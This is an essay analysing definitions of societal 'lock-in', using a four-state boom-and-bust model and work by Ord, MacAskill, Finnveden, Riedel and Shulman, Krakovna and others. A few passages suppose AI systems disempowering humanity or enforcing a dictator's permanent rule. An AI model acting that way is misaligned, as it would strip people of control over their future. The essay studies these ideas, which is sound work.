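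With a technology such as the QWERTY keyboard, lock-in can be total, and newcomers must adopt what everyone else uses. Sydow and colleagues doubt that organisations ever become so rigid, because people interpret the rules they follow and managers can order people to stop practices that don't work. They therefore describe lock-in as a matter of degree, with a fixed core pattern and some variation in how people carry it out, and compare it to a corridor. For example, a newspaper might build its whole working day around a nightly print run. Editors can change the layout, move meetings and shorten articles, but everyone still has to finish by ten o'clock. In a separate paper, Koch calls the freedom that remains after lock-in the "remaining range of variety".

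The corridor is a useful precedent because it shows experts on lock-in accepting that a locked-in system can move. But the boom-and-bust society varies more than the corridor allows. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) describe the variation inside the corridor as minor, consisting of different ways to follow one pattern. A bust is hardly a minor variation on a boom. They also reserve the term "path" for patterns that grew out of self-reinforcing feedback. A cycle that persisted only because of the weather would be confined to a band but would not be path-dependent in their sense.

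Dolfsma and Leydesdorff write of technologies that become locked in "into a specific trajectory". By this they mean a direction of development, which is narrower than the general sense of a trajectory as any sequence of states. Their model contains several "selection environments", which are whatever favours some versions of a technology over others. The market is one, because buyers reject some versions, and the technology itself is another. Each contributes a factor of (1 − x), so two of them acting on an amount of variation v give

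f(x) = v × (1 − x)².

This curve is U-shaped, and the system settles at its lowest point. If the curve is extended through time, the low point becomes the floor of a valley. The technology can move along the valley but not up its sides. For example, a company could improve its video recorders every year while every model still played the same kind of tape. The valley is more of an illustration than a result, because the equation does not include time.

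A society in a boom-and-bust cycle keeps returning to earlier states, but a technology in a valley may never do so, and only a very long fixed band will contain its whole development. We could instead let the band depend on the date, or describe each state by its distance from the valley floor, which can stay small even as the technology changes completely. MacAskill's phrase about a society stuck in a narrow range of trajectories fits this case better than his "region of state space".

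A society confined in one respect can also be free in others. MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever settled them first might then keep them indefinitely, so ownership would stay in a narrow band. He says this alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread without ownership changing. A defender of the confinement view can answer, as the defender of persistence did, that the society is locked in with respect to ownership but not opinion.

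### How a band gives way

The leaks described so far came from chance events, but a band can also fail because the rules change. In the logistic equation, x stays between 0 and 1 only if a is no greater than 4. Suppose a rises to 4.1 when x is 0.5. The next value is 1.025, which is above the earlier maximum of 1, and the one after that is about −0.105, which means extinction if x is a population. A small rise in the growth rate, with no random shock, eliminated a band that x could not leave before. Fishing had a similar effect on the lake trout, because it shrank the domain around them while the catch stayed much the same.

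Sometimes the change comes from outside. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that a lock-in between a market and a technology can break when a third selection environment, such as government policy, begins to act on them. The curve then has a hump as well as a dip, and a system resting in the dip can cross the hump into a different condition. Their example is the VHS video format, which became dominant in the early 1980s and kept its position well into the 1990s. The DVD did not displace it at once. But the DVD could also store computer data, so it gained users for reasons unrelated to video. Once it had enough of them, the whole market switched to it.

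A lock-in can also undermine itself. The same paper models two linked systems, such as a market and a technology, as two compartments that contain amounts x₁ and x₂ of some quantity. Each compartment produces the quantity at the same constant rate and loses it at a rate k. An exchange between them, of strength D, moves the quantity towards whichever compartment already has more, which is the reverse of ordinary diffusion. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a simple rule for the gap between the compartments:

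rate of change of (x₁ − x₂) = (2D − k) × (x₁ − x₂).

If k is 0.4 and D is 0.1, the bracket is −0.2, so any gap shrinks and the two systems stay in balance. If D rises to 0.3, the bracket becomes +0.2, and even a tiny gap grows until the balance breaks down. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff assume that D rises as the locked-in technology spreads, so its spread eventually removes the conditions that kept it in place.

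The four-state model can't represent a band that weakens in this way, because its probabilities never change. To include it, one would have to split boom and bust into early and late versions, with escape more likely from the late ones.

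## Lock-in as the loss of reachable futures

The boom-and-bust society stays within its band, but it can no longer reach some futures that were possible before it entered the cycle, such as falling under a lasting dictatorship or staying open for another thousand years. A definition of lock-in can start from that loss: a society is locked in when the set of futures still open to it has shrunk, however much it moves among those that remain.

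In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He writes that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". That set could contain only worlds without humans, only worlds where civilisation has collapsed for good, or only worlds where civilisation survives in a terrible form.

Because Ord speaks of a set of futures, a society can be locked in and still have a varied future. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he imagines a catastrophe that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers forever, narrowing humanity's potential "to very meager options". Over a hundred thousand years, the foragers might have good and bad seasons, move from valley to valley and adopt new religions, but they could never rebuild a city.

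### What potential consists of

Kritika Maheshwari, who reviewed Ord's book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, takes his "potential" to mean the set of all futures still open to us. She quotes his remark that extinction would "eliminate all possibilities but one". She also points out that this set includes futures full of war and genocide, so extinction would, awkwardly, be bad partly because it rules those out too. She suggests counting only the good futures.

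This is a bigger problem for a definition of catastrophe than for a definition of lock-in, which can be neutral about whether the lost futures were worth having. A society that made genocide impossible forever would be locked in to the extent that it had lost some futures, though most people would welcome that loss.

Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of futures determines potential, but remarks quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis show how he applies the idea. A collapse can count as an existential catastrophe even if there is a remote chance of recovery. So can an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress, although nobody's daily life would get worse. He compares that decision to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may close off most of what the child could have become. With climate change, he dates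 the catastrophe to the point of no return, which might come long before the worst of the harm. On this view, then, a society can become locked in while everything still looks normal.

Bostrom defined existential risks partly by the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test this definition on two cases of totalitarian rule. In one, a regime rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. They argue that the worst of the damage came with the takeover, because after it something was bound to wipe out humanity, and Bostrom's definition implies the same.

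The other regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But it also seems wrong to deny that it was one, since the reasons for preventing it are the same as for the first regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

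Suppose that freedom had seemed certain, and that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing. A takeover that leaves a 5% chance of escape reduces the expected value from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second catastrophe. If people escape instead, the expected value rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better in a story.

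Expected value is a good guide to how much a loss of futures matters, but it can fall without any such loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom suffer terribly and leave no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. The expected value of the future falls enormously, but nothing is locked in. Futures can also be lost while expected value stays the same. If an open society could become either of two equally good civilisations, settling permanently on one would rule out the other.

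### The price of a lost option

Economists were already studying lost options in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, consider land that people could develop or leave wild. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land will turn out to be.

For example, suppose developing a valley now would bring in £20 million over the next decade and £40 million after that. Left wild, the valley earns nothing for a decade, and is then worth either £100 million or nothing, with equal probability, depending on whether one of its plants yields a medicine. Someone who had to choose once and for all would develop it, because £60 million is more than the £50 million the wild valley is worth on average. But someone who can wait will know in ten years whether the plant yields a medicine. If it does, they keep the valley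 wild and have £100 million. If it doesn't, they develop the valley then and get £40 million. The average is £70 million, so waiting is better.

The knowledge adds £20 million to the value of preserving the valley, which would otherwise be £50 million. Economists call this £20 million the "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from a measure named after the economists Dixit and Pindyck, which is the net value of preservation when people can learn. In this example, that net value is the £10 million by which waiting beats developing now.

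This reasoning can apply even when neither choice is bad in itself. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, an essay about the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a social movement growing large. It argues that people who are very uncertain often have reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse.

An option has this kind of value only if people might learn something that would make them want to use it, and could then act on what they learned. People in the boom-and-bust society may work out that a different way of life would be far better, but the discovery is of no use to them if they can't leave the cycle. An option that nobody would ever want has no such value, but losing it still makes the set of possible futures smaller.

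### A definition from reachable sets

None of these authors defines lock-in using a reachable set, although Ord comes close. But their ideas suggest such a definition. Let Reach(s, T) be the set of states that a society now in state s has any chance of entering within a horizon T, including s itself. An event that takes a society from state s to state z causes lock-in if Reach(z, T) lacks some of the states in Reach(s, T), and the lock-in is greater when more states are missing.

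In the first version of the four-state model, where nothing leaks, an open society can reach boom or frozen within one century. Reaching bust takes at least two, because the society has to go through a boom first. Over two or more centuries, then, an open society can reach all four states. Entering the cycle reduces the number of reachable states to two, and freezing reduces it to one.

Only the frozen society is locked in under strict persistence, while the frozen and cycling societies are equally locked in under confinement. If lock-in is the loss of reachable states, both are locked in, but the frozen society has lost more. This definition also explains why "being in one of the four states" seemed an empty thing to be locked in to. An open society will always be in one of the four states, but it has lost none of them.

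This definition also changes how the pleasant society is classified. Its comfort may last for thousands of years, which was enough for lock-in on Finnveden's definition, contrary to MacAskill's intuition. But if its people can still turn to dictatorship, or to something better than what they have, they have lost no futures and are not locked in. The same is true of the long reflection, whose purpose is to keep futures open. The settled hegemon has lost every future in which its rival leads the world, but may have kept all the others.

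Someone might object that this definition makes lock-in depend too much on the past. Imagine two worlds with identical cycles of boom and bust. The first once had other futures within reach, while the second has been in the cycle since its first people appeared. Only the first has lost anything, so only the first is locked in, even though life in the two worlds is the same and neither can leave the cycle. A defender could accept this, since the second world never suffered a loss of futures that was worth preventing. The defender could instead compare each world with everything that beings like its inhabitants could have achieved, but then someone has to decide what that includes.

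It also matters whose options count, since a future may be open to a ruler and closed to everyone else. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem with Ord's description of locked-in aspects of the future as "almost impossible to change".

### Counting histories instead

"Futures" could also mean whole histories. Over the next ten centuries, a society in the cycle faces two possibilities each century, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, while a frozen society has one. An open society has 1,034, because it could stay open throughout, freeze in any of the ten centuries, or enter the cycle and follow one of 1,023 sequences of booms and busts.

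| Present state | States within reach over ten centuries | Possible ten-century histories |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 4 | 1,034 |
| Boom or bust | 2 | 1,024 |
| Frozen | 1 | 1 |

By this count, a society that enters the cycle has lost hardly anything. It has only ten fewer histories ahead of it than an open society, a difference of about 1%, and over twenty centuries it would have 20 fewer out of more than a million. Anyone who thinks the cycle is a clear case of lock-in will want to count states, but someone who cares about how much can still happen might prefer to count histories and conclude that a society in the cycle is nearly as free as an open one.

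Counting histories has two weaknesses. First, the result depends heavily on granularity. If historians recorded each frozen century as wet or dry, the dictatorship would also have 1,024 histories, all with the same ruler. If they stopped distinguishing booms from busts, the cycle would have only one history. The number of reachable states also depends on granularity, but extra distinctions affect the number of histories more because their effect compounds each century.

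The other weakness is that histories become impossible just because time passes. Of the open society's 1,034 histories, 521 begin with another open century, 512 with a boom and one with a freeze. If the society stays open for the next century, the histories that begin with a boom or a freeze, about half the total, become impossible, although the society is just as free as before. To avoid treating this as lock-in, one has to count the histories ahead of the society at each date over the same length of time, and compare those numbers.

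Greaves gives an everyday example of a future that closes. If you decide not to go to a party, you may never have a lifelong relationship with someone you would have met there. Everyone loses futures like this all the time, but when we call a society locked in, we usually mean that it can no longer reach whole kinds of future. Reachable states capture this better than histories do, provided the states are coarse enough.

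### When nothing is impossible

In the second version of the model, the leaks let every society reach any of the four states within ten centuries, so no society is locked in under the strict definition.

Greaves makes a similar argument against defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. Strictly speaking, perhaps nothing ever becomes impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation might put humanity back together. She also describes a more realistic case, a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, because people might still escape and achieve it, yet the takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that a definition of potential has to take probabilities into account.

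The simplest way to include them is to count a state as reachable only if the chance of entering it within the horizon is above some threshold. The table gives these chances for the second version of the model over ten centuries.

| Present state | Open | Boom | Bust | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Already there | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| Boom | 1% | Already there | Over 99% | 0.3% |
| Bust | 1% | Over 99% | Already there | 0.3% |
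| Frozen | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | Already there |

With a threshold of 5%, the reachable sets again contain four, two and one states. With a threshold of 0.5%, the open state becomes reachable from the other societies, so the sets contain four, three and two. If the threshold stays at 5%, the open state also becomes reachable once the horizon is extended to 52 centuries. As with confinement, a claim of lock-in is incomplete unless it specifies both a horizon and a probability.

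A threshold also allows reachable sets to grow again. If a frozen society reopens, even though this was unlikely, its set grows from one state back to four, which is the counterpart of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's eucatastrophe. Under the strict definition with no limit on the horizon, the set could never grow, because the society could already reach everything before reopening that it can reach afterward.

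The threshold may, however, make the pleasant society count as locked in after all. If its people could choose a dictatorship but almost certainly never will, the dictatorship falls below the threshold.

A threshold for each state separately can also mislead when there are many states. Suppose that an open society will become one of a thousand kinds of civilisation, all equally likely. Each has a probability of 0.1%, so none passes a 5% threshold, and the society would seem to have almost no possible futures even though it has the most. We can avoid this by finding the smallest group of states with a combined probability of at least 95% at the end of the horizon. For the thousand civilisations, this group has 950 members. In the four-state model, after ten centuries, it has four members for a society that is now open, two for one in the cycle and one for a frozen society.

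All of this requires probabilities, which should not simply be people's beliefs. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make itself permanent. People outside the inner circle still have hope and organise a resistance. If they later discover the truth, they will suddenly think that most good futures are very unlikely. But Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and people only learn of it later. A definition based on reachability gives this answer if it uses the actual chances of escape, which were already tiny before anyone outside the regime knew.

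### How much has been lost

Counting reachable states gives equal weight to a state that a society would almost certainly reach soon and one that it has only a small chance of reaching after ten thousand years. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give a finer measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They wanted to stop AI agents from causing needless damage during a task, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Earlier methods checked whether the agent could still return to its starting state. By that standard, an agent that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as one that breaks a hundred, because neither can go back.

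Their measure starts with the reachability of one state y from another state x:

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The number γ, which is at most 1, makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state that is certain to be reached in exactly a hundred steps has a reachability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is just the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. "Highest achievable" refers to the agent's best choice of actions.

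The loss from being in state s instead of a baseline state b is then the average fall in reachability over all n states:

loss = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y. The "max" means that a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero, so gains never cancel losses.

The four-state model has no choices, so R with γ = 1 is the probability of ever entering a state. In the version without leaks, an open society has a reachability of 1 for its own state and 0.5 for each of the others. If it enters a boom, the reachability of open falls from 1 to 0 and that of frozen from 0.5 to 0, while that of boom and bust rises from 0.5 to 1. The loss is (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. If the society freezes instead, it loses 1 for open and 0.5 each for boom and bust, so the loss is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

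| Version of the model | Loss from entering a boom | Loss from freezing |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks, γ = 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Leaks, γ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks, γ = 0.99 per century | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The middle row shows the same problem with leaks. Given unlimited time, a society in any state will eventually reach all the others, so it counts as having lost nothing. A modest discount on later futures solves this without a threshold, because an escape that takes a thousand centuries on average is then worth much less than being open already. But someone still has to choose the discount, which limits how much distant futures count, much as a horizon does.

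In simulations, Krakovna and colleagues let an agent reach its goal by a short route that permanently pushed a box into a corner or a longer route that left the box movable. Agents with the relative-reachability penalty learned to take the longer route. Agents with the older kind of penalty didn't, because both routes made the starting state unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to measure how many states an agent can reliably reach, as a related quantity called "empowerment" does. If one state becomes unreachable and another takes its place, the total stays the same despite the loss. For example, a civilisation might lose the ability to leave Earth in the same century that it learned to live on the sea floor. It would have as many options as before, but it would have lost one of the most important. Relative reachability would register that loss, and they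 suggest giving more weight to states that people value more.

The measure is hard to use outside small simulated worlds because it requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states instead. Anyone applying the measure to real societies would also need such a set and would have to decide which kinds of civilisation to include.

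The choice of baseline matters as well. In another simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent whose penalty compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the dish away. The agent does better if the baseline is what would have happened without its actions.

Societies also lose some futures whatever anyone does. Ord notes in *The precipice* that whole galaxies move beyond our reach every year as the universe expands, so the reachable set is shrinking. He argues that what matters is the relative loss, which is only about one part in five billion a year. Over a million years, humanity would lose about 0.02% of what it could reach, and no single event would cause the loss.

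The choice of baseline matters much more in the four-state model. Suppose one society entered the cycle ten centuries ago, when another was open. Measured against the open state, the loss is 0.375. But in the version without leaks, the second society has only an 11% chance of still being open, and is about as likely to be frozen as to be in the cycle. Averaged over the states it could now be in, the loss is only about 0.15.

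## Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about the future

When an open society enters the boom-and-bust cycle, anyone predicting its distant future has fewer possibilities to consider. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by this kind of change. They call an important feature of humanity's long-term future locked in at a particular time if how it will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability.

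Human extinction is one of their examples. In another, many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and become permanently unable to coordinate. Their departure ends the uncertainty about whether humanity would ever act as one. Only the absence of a common authority is locked in, and the groups may still fight, trade and change beyond recognition for as long as they last.

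The document separately defines "stable" as having a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is almost what Finnveden meant by "locked in" in his interview. Something can meet one of the document's definitions but not the other. The Moon will very probably still orbit the Earth in a million years, so its orbit is stable, but no event in human history locked it in, because it was never in doubt.

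They are most concerned about *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all these actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. They call the lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also count shorter periods as lock-in if these last at least millions of years and greatly affect how good the long-run future is. For example, values might stay within the subset for a billion years, until humanity's descendants meet an alien civilisation.

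A society can keep changing and still be locked in under either definition. Suppose that the powerful could adopt any of ten value systems today, and that some event leaves only three, which they then switch between every few centuries. Their values keep changing, but this is still global value lock-in. It is confinement to a band, with the added condition that the band used to be much wider.

### Measuring the fall

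The definition does not include a measure of uncertainty, but information theory has a standard one, called entropy, which is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has two. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

In the version of the four-state model without leaks, an open society eventually freezes or enters the cycle, with equal probability. At a date in the distant future, it therefore has a 0.5 probability of being frozen, 0.25 of being in a boom and 0.25 of being in a bust. The uncertainty about its state at that date is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The uncertainty about which pattern will hold, the freeze or the cycle, is only one bit, because the two are equally likely.

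| Present state | Uncertainty about the state at a distant date | Uncertainty about which pattern will hold |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Boom or bust | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Frozen | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Entering the cycle removes a third of the uncertainty about the society's state in the distant future, while freezing removes all of it. But both remove all the uncertainty about the pattern, so by that measure the boom-and-bust society is as locked in as the dictatorship. The pattern seems the better choice for a definition about how things turn out in the long run, because a society in the cycle keeps moving between boom and bust and never settles in either.

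Defining lock-in as a fall in uncertainty also excludes trivial features such as "being in one of the four states", which the persistence view had to count as locked in. Nobody was ever uncertain about these features, so no event could lock them in.

The value of the future can be even more predictable than its states. Over a very long time, booms take up about half of the cycle's centuries. If the value of the future is the sum of each century's value, then once a society enters the cycle, the average value per century is almost certain, even though nobody can predict which centuries will be good.

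In this model, uncertainty falls all at once, in the century when a society stops being open. Until then, its distant future has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, whether it has been open for one century or fifty.

With leaks, the result depends on how far ahead one looks. Far enough ahead, the probability of being in each state no longer depends on where a society is now, so no event reduces the uncertainty about that date. Ten centuries ahead, the uncertainty about the state still differs widely, at about 1.84 bits for a society that is now open, 1.06 for one in the cycle and 0.07 for a frozen one.

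### Path-dependence without a bright line

MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows. He also argues that it makes lock-in "basically just a large amount of predictable path-dependence". The definition sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or for a "significant" reduction in it, so it doesn't sharply separate lock-in from other events that shape the future.

Information theory supports him on the main point. If a later outcome depends at all on how an earlier event goes, then learning how the event went reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average. Every event with path-dependent effects on the far future therefore locks something in to some degree.

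MacAskill's example of American or Chinese hegemony shows how small that degree can be. Suppose that, before anyone builds superintelligence, the two countries are equally likely to become dominant. In the distant future, the world will have one of two kinds of government, X or Y, and X has a 70% chance if the United States wins and a 30% chance if China wins. The winner then makes a difference of forty percentage points to the probability of X. But uncertainty about the form of government falls only from 1 bit to 0.88, and both kinds remain quite likely whoever wins.

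If no rival can ever displace the winning country, its leadership is locked in, but the form of government is not, because the range of likely forms is no smaller than before. MacAskill still finds it useful to call such a society locked in, because it has passed a moment that strongly determines which features will eventually occur.

An event can have a large effect without reducing uncertainty. Suppose that a society has a 90% chance of permanent freedom and a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship, until an unlikely coup reverses the odds. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits both before and after the coup, so anyone who judged the coup by the fall in uncertainty would conclude that it didn't matter, even though it raised the chance of permanent dictatorship from 10% to 90%. Uncertainty still falls on average, because the coup usually doesn't happen, and freedom then becomes slightly more certain.

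### What replaces the term

MacAskill therefore makes *persistent path-dependence* his central concept. It covers any effect that meets his three conditions for not washing out: path-dependence, long duration and a predictable influence on the value of the future. Elsewhere he calls these contingency, persistence and significance.

The contest for hegemony could meet all three. Either country might win, the winner might stay dominant indefinitely, and the two futures might differ in value. MacAskill responds to the objection that nobody can judge which future would be better by comparing this judgement with one that many people already make about AI. AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks that a takeover would be bad in the long term must think that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason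 why people could justify a view on that comparison but not on American versus Chinese hegemony.

His replacement still requires the effect of an event to persist, but it doesn't require any particular condition of society to last. In the model without leaks, a society that enters the cycle this century will always have different prospects from one that freezes. A million years later, the cycling society has an even chance of being in a boom, while the frozen one has no chance.

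The concept also includes effects that few people would call lock-in. For example, MacAskill argues that early inventions brought all later technological progress forward, making every generation since richer than it would otherwise have been. This effect has lasted until now, and it was path-dependent, because before the industrial revolution an invention might easily have come much later.

MacAskill gives two reasons for using "lock-in" only as shorthand for a large amount of path-dependence. The term caused a lot of confusion when he was drafting his essay. It can also make people underestimate how much they could achieve by changing civilisation's course, presumably because they look only for events that settle everything.

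He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, so it can measure uncertainty when only the value of the outcome matters. For example, suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If the variance fell by a third, one outcome would have a probability of about 79% and the other about 21% by the end of the century. That would be a huge change in humanity's prospects, but either outcome could still happen.

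He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as a global concentration of power. He thinks even a world dictatorship might not lead to one specific future, because the dictator might later give up power or rethink their values. But he thinks a dictator would be more likely to entrench their power, and less likely to reflect, than a society with open debate. A takeover would therefore greatly change how likely different futures are, without making any one of them certain.

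### Dating a gradual lock-in

Uncertainty about the future can fall gradually, so lock-in need not happen at a particular moment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a group of powerful actors who at first make society stable for only a few decades. They use that time to extend its stability to a few centuries while they think about what they want. Over hundreds of years they grow more confident in their values and less likely ever to depart far from them, until those values are highly stable.

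MacAskill calls a similar process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years. During that time they make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, and during those twenty they secure another forty. A persistence test in the first year would show only a ten-year hold on power. But if an informed observer could already tell that each period would probably lead to the next, most of the uncertainty about who will rule in a thousand years would be gone by then. MacAskill suggests that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

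He even considers it possible that the American founders achieved this. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in a recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligence first, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future. But an observer in 1789 could hardly have expected this. The founders' decision alone would therefore have removed little of the uncertainty about the future, and most of the fall would come much later.

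Permanent institutions do not guarantee a predictable future either. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought forever, or until one destroyed another. The reader suspected that natural selection would take over, and that the future would then be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. If so, each power could keep its values for as long as it survived, but the world's long-run future would remain highly uncertain.

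### A society that was always going to cycle

One objection is that a society can be stuck without any fall in uncertainty. Suppose that an open society in the model can never freeze, and that each century it stays open with probability 0.8 and otherwise enters a boom. From the start, there is no uncertainty about its future pattern and one bit of uncertainty about whether the distant future will be a boom or a bust. Neither amount changes when the society enters the cycle. It can never be open again after that, so it becomes locked in at that point if lock-in is a loss of reachable futures, but it never does if lock-in is a fall in uncertainty about the long run.

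The same problem could affect real forecasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* that three of the rival claims about the long-run future amount to the view that it is basically determined already. One of these is that humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. If so, extinction would hardly change the odds of humans existing in two million years, because those odds were always close to zero. Extinction would then not lock in humanity's absence at that date, although they give it as an example of a lock-in event.

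Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can accept this, because they argue instead that some of the most important features of the future are undetermined now but could become determined relatively soon. Their definition covers the events that would determine those features. If a society was always going to end up in the cycle, there was no such event and nothing for anyone to prevent. Delaying the cycle might still be worthwhile, but it would not change the distant future. MacAskill's first condition also excludes this case, since an effect that was bound to happen is not path-dependent.

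This answer is good for someone deciding what to work on, but less satisfying as an account of what "lock-in" means. A person born in a locked cell is locked in, even if they could never have been anywhere else. Defining lock-in by reachable futures had a similar problem, because it classified two worlds with identical cycles differently.

A defender could also compare the society with other civilisations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest imagining an observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. Suppose that half of these were in the cycle from the beginning and half never entered it. The observer would start with one bit of uncertainty about a new civilisation's pattern and lose it on learning the civilisation's starting conditions. On this reading, the society that was always in the cycle became locked in at its origin. But the answer then depends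 on which civilisations count as similar. If the observer had only ever seen civilisations with cycles, there would again be no uncertainty to lose.

### Better forecasts

The opposite problem is that uncertainty can fall without any change in society. Suppose that historians in the year 3000 discover that their civilisation has been repeating the same two-hundred-year cycle for millennia. The discovery makes them much more certain about its distant future, but it does not lock anything in, because the cycle already existed.

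The imagined observer is meant to solve this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the observer is very well informed but still treats some processes, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random because they are effectively unpredictable. This observer would have known about the cycle long before the historians did, so the discovery would not change the relevant probabilities.

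One advantage of this definition is that it allows people to be uncertain about whether something is stable. Saying that a new regime is 50% likely to be very stable means there is an even chance that the observer would give it a very high probability of lasting. Such a regime has roughly a 50% chance of surviving for a thousand years, assuming it falls soon if it is not stable. A regime with a 50% chance of falling each century has only about a 0.1% chance of surviving that long.

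However, the observer must not know too much. If the laws of nature fixed every event in advance, an all-knowing observer could predict the whole future from the beginning. That observer would never have any uncertainty to lose, so nothing could become locked in. The definition therefore needs a reasonably clear distinction between what a very well-informed observer could predict and what nobody could.

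Beyond some point, extra knowledge would probably add very little to what the observer could predict about history, although nobody knows where that point is. Chaos gives some reason to think so. In the chaotic version of the logistic equation, a difference of 0.001 in the starting value made the forecast useless after eleven steps, and measuring the start ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a few steps. Weather is similarly hard to forecast far ahead, and it can affect harvests, battles and who meets whom.

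Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge another weakness in the definition. It does not distinguish a society rashly fixed to one person's current best guess about how society should be from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. The observer could be equally confident about the future of both. They accept this weakness partly because Ord's alternative requires someone to specify whose options count.

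### An attempt to measure narrowing

No real observer has watched millions of civilisations, so researchers need something they can measure. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the diversity of people's ideas. It studies large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. The paper hypothesises that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones. It defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, and treats a loss of diversity as an early sign.

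One mathematical model has an AI adviser and a group of people all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements and reports an overall estimate to the AI, which combines the estimates and sends the combined estimate back to everyone. The people treat it as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their updated estimates to the AI and count that evidence again when the next combined estimate comes back.

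Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. If N is the total number of participants including the AI, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI's, the group is certain to settle on a false answer when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually. With a hundred people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that the product does not automatically exceed 1 in very large groups, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

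Above the threshold, the model resembles lock-in in the sense of a fall in uncertainty. The loop multiplies the earliest measurements the most, so the false answer the group settles on depends on chance errors near the start. Below the threshold, the group also ends up agreeing, but anyone who knew the true number could have predicted the result from the beginning. Diversity disappears in both cases, so its loss can be a sign of either lock-in or people gradually learning the truth.

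Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The authority read everyone's views and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result held across eight runs. It shows that the loop can produce convergence, but the simulated people received no new evidence about the world, which might have made their views diverge again.

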